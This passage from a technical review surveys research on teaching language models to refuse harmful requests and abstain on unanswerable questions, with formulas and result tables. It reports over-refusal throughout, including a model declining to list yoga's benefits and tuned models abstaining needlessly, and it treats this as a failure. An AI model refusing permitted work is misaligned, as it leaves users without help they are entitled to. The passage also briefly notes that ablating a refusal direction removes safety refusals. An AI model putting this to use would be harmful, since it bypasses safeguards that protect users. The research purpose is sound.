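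The other two models, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral, had much weaker results. Without prompts, they refused fewer than half of the unsafe requests, and the prompts made a large difference. Training on more refusals didn't reliably help. Averaged over four sets of harmful requests, Mistral refused 60% after training with 100 refusals and 41% after training with 500. So it can take more than a handful of examples to bring out what a model learned in pretraining, and the number needed varies between models of similar size.

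An and colleagues also tried this without training, by putting three ordinary answers and one refusal, without the requests, into a base model's prompt. GPT-4 rated the model's replies about as highly for both safety and helpfulness as when the requests were included. However, the prompt also included an explicit statement that the assistant could reject some topics, so the single refusal was not the only source of the rule.

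### Training on one unanswerable question

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained a model on a single question, which changed when it abstains. The question asks what a 36-minute payphone call costs, but gives the price per minute only for the time after the sixteenth minute. Qwen3 models often identify such a gap in their written reasoning, then make up the missing figure and answer anyway.

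The method uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy stays fixed and receives an extra two-sentence instruction, to answer if the question can be answered from the information given and to abstain if it can't. The student copy receives only the question. At each training step, the student writes 32 attempts. At every token of an attempt, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far, and adjusts the student to reduce

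$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\Big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an attempt of $T$ tokens, $c$ is the instruction, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the teacher. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the student's and teacher's probabilities are. If the student has an 80% chance of continuing by assuming a price, the teacher has a 10% chance, and each otherwise stops, the term is 1.36. It falls to zero when the probabilities match. After ten such steps, the student behaves much as though it had the instruction.

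Li and Gu tested the models on 744 questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The first figure in each cell is the share of the 340 answerable questions the model got right, and the second is the share of the 404 unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Model | Before training | Untrained, with the instruction | After training, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
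| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.7% / 53.5% | 82.6% / 69.6% | 83.8% / 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.6% / 47.0% | 90.3% / 74.8% | 87.1% / 86.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.1% / 47.8% | 90.0% / 78.7% | 89.1% / 85.9% |

The two larger models did better overall than they did after one pass through 1,120 questions with the same method. Training gave the 4B model about 158 more correct abstentions and about 12 fewer correct answers. That is a net gain on a test where more than half of the questions are unanswerable, but far fewer might be in ordinary use. At these rates, training would reduce the model's total number of right responses if under about 8% of questions were unanswerable. A developer might still accept that if invented answers do more damage than needless abstentions.

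Li and Gu restored the opening price to the payphone question, which made it answerable, and repeated the training. The 4B model then abstained on 45.8% of unanswerable questions, slightly less than before any training. This suggests that the missing information caused the earlier improvement. However, training on a different answerable problem, about picking apples, raised the figure to 60.9%, so missing information may not explain all of the improvement. Training on five short questions without numbers, such as one asking which option an unstated rule had selected, raised it to 76.7% on average, so the training questions did not need to be mathematical.

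Even before the training, the 4B model's written reasoning often identified that a question was unanswerable. The training mostly made the model more likely to abstain once it had identified the problem. On the 404 unanswerable questions, the model identified the problem 316 times before training but answered anyway in 135 of those cases. After training, it identified the problem 356 times and answered anyway in 16.

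This is not quite learning from a good example, because nobody wrote an example of abstaining for the student to copy, and the rule came from the instruction to the teacher. Someone also had to pick a suitable question, and the two questions on which student and teacher disagreed least produced almost no improvement. Qwen3 models had also already been extensively fine-tuned, so they may have learned to spot missing information during that fine-tuning. Li and Gu accept that their method needs a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain, which many base models would not.

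### What happens inside the model

If fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught, the internal mechanism for declining should already exist in the base model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the average internal activity of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, it found one direction in that activity that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga could be dangerous.

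In 2024 tests, directions taken from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also increased refusals in the base versions. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. The match was weaker in LLaMA 1, the only one of the three models whose training data predate ChatGPT.

More recent work suggests that pretraining gives a model an understanding of moral content but not most of its refusal mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which has public checkpoints, through 25 stages of training. At every stage, a simple classifier could identify moral content from the model's internal activity with 100% accuracy. The directions that represent this content turned once, during supervised fine-tuning, but kept a cosine similarity of 0.76 with their earlier form (1 means the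 same direction and 0 means unrelated). The final refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, about twice what a comparable random direction would give. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the refusal direction of a smaller OLMo 2 model partly to the opening words of the refusals in its training data.

A model can recognise harm without refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmfulness can still be decoded from the internals of models whose refusals have weakened.

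Something similar happens with abstention. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten instruction-tuned models at the moment before they write the first word of a reply. They divided the vocabulary into a set $\mathcal{A}$ of tokens that open an abstention, as in "I don't know", and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of all the rest, and defined a margin

$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

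where $z_t(x)$ is the model's score for token $t$ after prompt $x$. A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. In one of their examples, an unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25, which makes the likeliest answering token about 26 times as probable as the likeliest abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered many questions despite some internal sign that they shouldn't.

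To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the parts of the network. Typically, about 5% of the parts accounted for most of the decision. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that push towards abstaining mostly act in the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to overcome the accumulated push towards answering. Amplifying the answering parts almost eliminated needless abstentions, but when the abstaining parts were amplified, even a thousandfold, the network still answered many unanswerable questions.

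Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to read these parts directly. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. So the models held more information about answerability than they used. But the classifier learned from questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and good answers alone don't provide those labels. All ten models had also been through instruction tuning, so the study can't show how much of the signal came from pretraining.

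### What pretraining can and cannot teach about limits

The evidence is strongest when a reader could tell from the prompt alone why a model should decline, for example because the user intends to trick somebody or a price is missing. People have written a lot about both kinds of case, and a model trained on that writing can apply the same distinctions to new prompts. Response Tuning shows this for harm in two of its four models, and the reasoning of the Qwen3 models shows it for missing information. The refusal rates of base models are weaker evidence because they also count responses that apologize and then claim incompetence.

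The view is much less useful when a model needs to know which facts it has stored. As with the birthdays, an "I don't know" in the training text reflects what its writer knew. Li and Gu note that their method can't help with factual errors when even the teacher shows no sign of doubt, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Deferral is harder still, because a model can't learn how reliable a particular pathologist is from any amount of general text.

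Tests of abstention show a similar split. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained nearly perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never abstained when they should have on a set of medical cases. More accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their pretraining data ended.

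## The view that declining must itself be demonstrated

A developer can build fine-tuning data that show a model where its own knowledge ends, which pretraining text can't do. People who hold this view accept that examples of answers alone won't teach a model when to decline. They think SFT needs no bad completions if the good ones include declining in the right places.

Learning theory partly supports this view. A refusal is a good completion, but it also marks its prompt as one the model should not answer. A learner that sees both answers and refusals therefore has examples from both sides of the boundary between them. This is the textbook setting, in which even half-planes can be learned from a modest number of examples. For abstention, every "I don't know" would also have to follow a question whose answer the model doesn't know, unlike in the birthday model. The data would then demonstrate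 the lookup table's rule of declining when there is no record. But without some internal sign of which facts it has stored, the model could only memorise the target for each training question.

### Targets that depend on the model

Suppose a fine-tuning set gives the correct name of the chemistry teacher in Ghent. If a model stored the name in pretraining, the example is a good demonstration of recalling a fact. A model that never stored the name has no way to work it out, so apart from this one fact, the example can only teach it to produce a plausible name when asked that kind of question. Some experiments suggest that models do learn to guess from such examples.

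Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether the training targets have to match the model's own knowledge. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. Where Llama had failed to answer reliably, the target was an admission of ignorance. They then repeated the training with targets based on the failures of two other models of the same size.

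| Whose failures set the targets | Right answers | Proper abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B's own | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B's | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan 2 7B's | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Borrowed targets lowered the combined share of right answers and proper abstentions from 75% to 69% and 62%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the borrowed datasets also contained more "I don't know" targets, and a model that sees this reply more often gives it more often. Some of the drop may therefore come from the number of these targets rather than from which questions they were paired with.

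### Sorting the questions

Researchers call the usual procedure refusal-aware tuning, although it deals with abstention. It has four steps:

1. The developer takes a set of questions with reference answers and puts each one to the model.
2. The developer compares the model's reply with the reference, often by checking whether the reference appears in it.
3. Where the model was right, the target stays an answer. Where it was wrong, the developer replaces the target with "I don't know".
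4. The developer fine-tunes the same model on all the questions and their targets, using the ordinary SFT loss.

The main choice is how to decide what the model knows. Three early versions did this differently: R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues), the methods in *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), and the "Idk" dataset (Cheng and colleagues).

| | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
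|---|---|---|---|
| Tries per question | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Known if | the one try is right | at least one try is right | all ten tries are right |
| Target if known | reference answer, then "I am sure" | one of the model's right answers | one of the model's right answers |
| Target if unknown | reference answer, then "I am unsure" | an apology for being unable to answer | a statement that the question is beyond its knowledge |

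The main version of R-Tuning keeps every answer in the training data. It still trains the model to answer questions it previously couldn't answer, but adds a statement of uncertainty after those answers. A developer can use that statement to withhold them. Zhang and colleagues tested replacing the answers only as a variant.

If a model gets a question right in three of ten tries, Yang and colleagues teach it to answer, Cheng and colleagues teach it to abstain, and R-Tuning does one or the other based on a single try. By Chow's rule, answering with a one-in-ten chance of being right makes sense only if the penalty for declining is at least 90% of the penalty for a wrong answer, while insisting on certainty makes sense only if the penalty for declining is almost zero. So the developer sets a penalty for wrong answers when sorting the questions, even though the SFT loss has no term for it. The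 sorting is also noisy. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time passes a test requiring ten correct answers in ten tries only 35% of the time, and one that it gets right 10% of the time passes a test requiring at least one correct answer in ten tries 65% of the time.

The finished dataset contains only good examples, but each "I don't know" target is there because the model failed a graded test. These methods can therefore show only that the grades don't have to appear in the training data, not that a developer can do without them.

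Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how scattered they were by their entropy,

$$u=-\sum_{j}p(a_j\mid q)\,\ln p(a_j\mid q),$$

where $p(a_j\mid q)$ is the share of the ten samples that gave answer $a_j$ to question $q$. Ten identical answers give $u=0$, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. They added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most scattered answers. They judged the results by average precision, which is high when a model's right answers rank above its wrong ones by confidence. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, sorting by entropy gave 95.4% on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and 66.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Sorting with the answer key gave 94.4% and 68.9%.

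Agreement between samples can thus partly replace grades. But this method treats a misconception as knowledge if the model repeats it ten times. It also marks half the questions as uncertain, no matter how many the model can answer.

### What the tuning achieved

On the same two sets, the LLaMA model scored 94.0% and 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. R-Tuning therefore helped a lot on the exam questions but hardly at all on ParaRel.

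In Cheng and colleagues' test, Llama 2 7B reliably knew the answers to 45% of the questions. When it was told to reply "I don't know" where appropriate, but not trained to do so, it correctly answered 37.4% of the questions and properly abstained on 29.6%. Fine-tuning raised proper abstentions to 46.2% but cut correct answers to 28.6%. The tuned model abstained on more than 40% of the questions it reliably knew.

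Yang and colleagues used 8,000 trivia questions and the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The table shows how often the model abstained on questions that neither it nor the original model got right, where higher is better, and on questions the original model got right, where lower is better.

| Method | Abstained where both failed | Abstained where the original was right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% |
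| Training with the one-in-ten threshold | 47.7% | 9.9% |
| The same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| Training on one target for each try | 67.7% | 15.9% |

Training with the threshold beat the instruction on both counts, so it did more than make the model more cautious in general. In the second version of the training, known answers open with a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but", chosen according to how many of the ten tries were right. The last version has no threshold. A question that the model got right three times in ten appears in the data ten times, three times with a right answer as the target and seven times with an abstention. A model that matched these proportions would abstain on that question 70% of the time. But Yang and colleagues tested the model by taking its most likely output, so the method should work roughly like a threshold of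 one half.

The basic procedure still works on newer models. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning with replaced answers to Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They measured abstention by F1 score, which combines the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains with the share of its abstentions that fall on unknown questions. Instructing Qwen3 to abstain when uncertain gave an F1 of 55, and R-Tuning gave 74. For Llama 3, the scores were 35 and 72. F1 scores for answering known questions changed by less than two points in both models. The study included no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it can't show how much the leading models would gain.

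### Why tuned models abstain too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace the over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

One conflict is between similar questions. A model may know the capital of one Pacific island state but not of its neighbour. The network represents the two questions almost identically, but the target is a name for one and "I don't know" for the other. For each question with an "I don't know" target, Zhu and colleagues looked for an answered question whose internal representation had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and they found many such pairs across several models and datasets.

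This conflict should cause mistakes in both directions, so it doesn't fully explain why the models abstain too much. The mix of targets may explain the rest. In the refusal-aware datasets that Zhu and colleagues built, four questions in five had "I don't know" as their target, so a model that can't tell two questions apart is more likely to match the target by abstaining.

The other conflict arises because the model changes during training. The developer sorts the questions once, before training, but fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling what it already stored. Some questions labelled "I don't know" are then ones it has become able to answer. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues did a trial run in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the questions it knew best and then retested it. Among the MMLU questions where it had given the right option a probability below 50%, the probability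 rose for 69%. However, that figure counts even tiny rises, and on trivia questions with free-form answers only 12% to 23% improved. Outdated targets may therefore matter less for free-form trivia, which most of these studies use.

### Removing the doubtful questions

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, leaves out the questions most likely to cause these conflicts. It drops any unknown question on which the model improved during the rehearsal. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model's answers agreed most and the unknown ones on which they agreed least. As a side effect, the model gets few "I don't know" targets for questions to which it consistently gives the same wrong answer, as it does with misconceptions.

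They compared models using a score that, written out, is

$$\mathrm{THS}=P_c-\frac{P_c^{0}}{P_w^{0}}\,P_w ,$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the shares of questions that the tuned model answers rightly and wrongly, and $P_c^{0}$ and $P_w^{0}$ are the same shares for the original model. Declining at random reduces both shares in proportion and scores zero.

| Llama 3 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
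|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, sorting by correctness only | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| Trivia, sorting by correctness only | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 |
| Trivia, CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a cure for over-refusal, but models trained with it declined more often than before. Across two models and four question sets, right answers fell in seven of the eight comparisons, and so did wrong answers. CRaFT scores higher because it removes more wrong answers than right ones, and because the score weights wrong answers heavily. On MMLU, the original model gave about two right answers for every wrong one, so in the score, avoiding one wrong answer makes up for losing about two right ones. If that weight is changed, CRaFT's MMLU result is an improvement only if a wrong answer counts against a model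 at least 0.9 times as much as a right answer counts for it.

An, Lou and colleagues use the model's internal activity to find the doubtful questions. Their method, GeoDe, trains a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict from the activity $\mathbf{x}$ whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a flat boundary between known and unknown questions, and the distance of a new question from this boundary is

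$$d(\mathbf{x})=\frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learned. Close to the boundary is a "gray zone" where the probe does little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6. GeoDe discards the nearest 75% of the questions, uses the probe's verdict to set the targets for the rest, and fine-tunes as usual.

Their measure of reliability combines the F1 scores for answering and abstaining. On trivia questions, GeoDe raised it from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 scored 73.2 using only the questions nearest to the boundary, and 76.2 using a much simpler filter, which kept questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. That filter achieved nearly half of GeoDe's gain without a probe, but it requires ten graded answers per question. Discarding too many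 questions also lowered the score, which fell to 68.1 when they kept only 6%.

These gains are modest, and the trade-off remains. When the researchers trained the models on a higher proportion of answered questions, the models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of tuning cannot eliminate needless abstentions and invented answers at the same time.

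### Changing one response in forty

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a study from September 2026, comes closest to testing the view directly, because it compares removing bad demonstrations with replacing them. The researchers used four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and ordinary fine-tuning data. For every training example, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight would change the model's tendency to abstain on 300 separate questions that call for abstaining, mainly because they have no known answer or contain a false premise. They selected the 2.5% of examples estimated to encourage abstaining most and the 2.5% estimated to discourage it most.

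One example in the group that discourages abstention asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and its original response confidently compares them. In the largest model, OLMo 2 7B, deleting the examples in this group had weak and unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and so did doubling the weight of the examples that encourage abstention. Both changes should have made the model abstain more if responses like this one teach it to answer when it shouldn't. Keeping the prompts and rewriting the responses as abstentions increased abstention much more reliably in the same model, and rewriting them to encourage answering reduced it.

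| Responses rewritten as abstentions | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | Abstentions that were proper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 77.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 50.2% | 72.7% |
| The 2.5% that should encourage abstaining most | 59.7% | 70.7% |
| The 2.5% that should discourage it most | 63.3% | 67.7% |

This is good evidence that a model needs demonstrations of declining, since deleting a bad demonstration puts nothing in its place. It also matters which examples are rewritten, because rewriting random ones did much less. Rewriting gave good control over how much OLMo 2 7B abstained, but the share of questions on which it chose correctly between answering and abstaining stayed at 70%, because the needless abstentions cancelled out the extra proper ones.

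The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. Rewriting the encouraging group raised OLMo 2 7B's safety score on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful prompts, from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged. Its XSTest score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, and the researchers attribute the drop to over-refusal. But the XSTest score fell just as far when they rewrote the same group's responses to encourage compliance, so over-refusal can't be the whole explanation.

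### Refusals and their look-alikes

The number of refusals a developer needs depends on the model and on what counts as success. With 13 refusals in its training data, LIMA responded safely to six of ten malicious prompts. In the Response Tuning experiments, training on 500 refusals paired with their prompts was enough for models to refuse most unsafe requests.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on general conversations, after which it refused 55% of unsafe requests. Adding about 10,000 examples of declining, which covered safety and four other reasons to decline, raised this to 99%. But the model also began to decline more harmless look-alikes, which are prompts that resemble the ones to decline but deserve an answer. The rate rose from 1% to 32%. When the researchers also included about 1,000 look-alikes with answers, it fell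 to 18%, and the model still refused 99% of unsafe requests. However, the share of incomplete questions it correctly declined fell from 92% to 87%.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started with models that already had safety training. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 harmful prompts disguised, for example, as role-play, and sampled 64 responses to each. Three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that the model answered safely only some of the time, and used one of its own safe responses to each as the training target. Developers can set the same rules about harm for every model, but the demonstrations a model still needs depend on where it fails, so developers have to find them for each model by having its responses graded.

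The table shows the results of training on half of these prompts (about 1,200), with and without an equal number of answered look-alikes, which are harmless prompts in the style of an attack. The range covers two test sets.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Successful attacks | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
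| Hardest half, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Without look-alikes, the model learned to refuse almost anything in the style of an attack. Pairing partly corrected this, but the model still refused more look-alikes than it had before training. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model did worse, refusing 90% to 94% of look-alikes after training on the hardest half, and 66% to 72% with pairing.

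Pairing gives similar prompts opposite targets, which is what causes trouble in refusal-aware tuning. The two cases probably differ in how easily the model can tell the prompts apart. A request to pick a lock in a heist story and a request to break into a neighbour's house are worded differently, so the model can learn to distinguish them. The questions about the two island capitals differ mainly in what the model has stored, and its internal activity shows that difference less clearly.

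### Adjusting refusals after training

With ordinary SFT, a developer who wants fewer refusals has to change the data and train again. Jain and colleagues avoid this by putting a special token at the start of every refusal in the training data and another at the start of every answer. The trained model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else, so the probability it gives to the refusal token works as a score for the prompt. The developer sets a threshold $T$, and the system starts its reply with the refusal token whenever

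$$p(\text{refusal token}\mid x)>T .$$

This makes demonstrated declining a threshold system like those in selective prediction, but with a score the model learned from good examples. Even without a threshold, training with the tokens reduced the share of look-alikes wrongly declined from 18% to 13%. Setting $T$ to 0.1 raised the share of incomplete questions properly declined from 91% to 95%, but also raised the share of look-alikes wrongly declined to 23%.

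A separate refusal token for each reason to decline gives finer control. With a threshold of 0.1 for only two of the five reasons, the model declined 94% of questions with no definite answer, up from 86%, and 90% of requests that treat it as a person, up from 85%. The look-alike rate hardly changed, at 12%. Jain and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, so the gain on new prompts may be smaller. Choosing thresholds this way also requires prompts labeled for whether the model should decline.

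Cheng and colleagues built a similar control for abstention. They combined the datasets from all ten of their thresholds and added a confidence level to each prompt to indicate which threshold had set the target. A user can make the model abstain less or more often by changing the level in the prompt.

Neither control always works, because the model can write a reply that doesn't match its token. In Jain and colleagues' test, it declined in 46 of the 323 replies that began with the answer token, and raising the threshold can't prevent such refusals.

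## The view that wrong answers must carry a cost

People who hold the last of the six views argue that a model learns when to abstain only if wrong answers score worse in training than abstentions do. They say imitation leaves out the comparison between a wrong answer and no answer. A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, but should abstain if a nurse has asked for the highest safe dose of a drug for a child. A developer who sets a threshold for the refusal token has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one mistake, and the demonstrations don't determine that number.

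The SFT loss doesn't reflect this comparison. If a model assigns 10% probability to the demonstrated wording of a dose, the loss is the same whether the other 90% goes to different wordings of that dose or to a lethal one. A developer can build a penalty for wrong answers into the data by choosing which questions get "I don't know" as their target, as refusal-aware tuning does. But that choice sets one penalty for the whole dataset, and the model gets no signal about how harmful its own mistakes would have been.

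### Why guessing wins under ordinary marking

The singleton-rate bound concerns errors that arise in pretraining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation for why those errors survive later training. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so tuning a model to do well on them teaches it to guess.

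The proof is short. A grader $g$ gives every possible response a score of 0 or 1. It gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model doesn't know which responses are right, but it has some beliefs about them, and the expected score of a response is the probability that it is right. At least one response must have a probability above zero, so

$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}[g(r)]\;>\;0\;=\;\mathbb{E}[g(\text{"I don't know"})].$$

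Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that can give partial credit for admitting ignorance. They also give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

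| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Subtracting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p-\lambda(1-p)$. This is above zero when

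$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds $t$, the developer sets the right-hand side to $t$ and solves for the penalty for a wrong answer, which gives $\lambda=t/(1-t)$. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with the penalty for declining equal to $1-t$.

| Confidence needed, $t$ | Penalty, $t/(1-t)$ | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
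|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, as some school exams do. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right, because the best level of caution depends on how large the penalty is. If the penalty is stated, one model could adjust to each threshold.

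Stating a penalty in the prompt doesn't change models' behavior much. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of the time questions from three benchmarks in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that they could abstain and that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

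Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training has made answering a habit that instructions can't override. But overconfidence could produce the same result. A model that assigns every answer a 99.5% chance of being correct should answer even when the penalty for an error is 100. It would be applying the rule correctly to a bad estimate. Either problem would need to be fixed in training.

### Rewards with three outcomes

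In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. A common method, GRPO, samples several attempts at each question and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less so.

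*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters whether abstaining has its own reward. Suppose a group has two attempts, one wrong and one that abstains. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns −1, both attempts get the same reward, so $A_i$ is zero for each and the model learns nothing from the group. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the abstention gets $A_i=1$ and the wrong answer gets −1. In larger groups with the same three rewards, an abstention has a positive $A_i$ whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold from the table above.

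This also avoids the outdated labels of refusal-aware tuning, because every score reflects what the model can currently do. But the scores have to be accurate. When Wei and colleagues checked answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, their trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got almost none right. The rule probably marked many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so abstaining scored better on average than answering.

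Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, the model for a time abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then recovered to 10% while still abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. A model that had lost the ability to solve puzzles could not have recovered this way. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and did not recover.

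The results were less tidy on competition mathematics, with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 for wrong answers was worthwhile, since the model gave up only one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 made the model give up about seven right answers for each further wrong one it avoided. That is too many for homework help but perhaps not for drug doses, because the answer depends on how bad a mistake is, which the developer had to specify.

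Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train the single adjustable model that Kalai and colleagues hope for. They varied the penalty at random during training and stated it in each prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A copy trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. So far, the penalty in the reward has had much more effect than the penalty in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who wants a different penalty for errors therefore generally has to retrain the model or pick another.

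Having several copies does allow a simple kind of deferral, in which each question goes to the most cautious copy first and moves to a bolder one after each abstention. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five copies got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. It got the other 10.0% wrong, because the last copy answers every question that reaches it. Stopping one copy earlier gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, hardly different from using the penalty-1 copy alone.

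### Varying the reward for abstaining

A developer can also change the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p>(1+r)/2$. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of $r$ on two small models, using medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". Each cell in the last two columns shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

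| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

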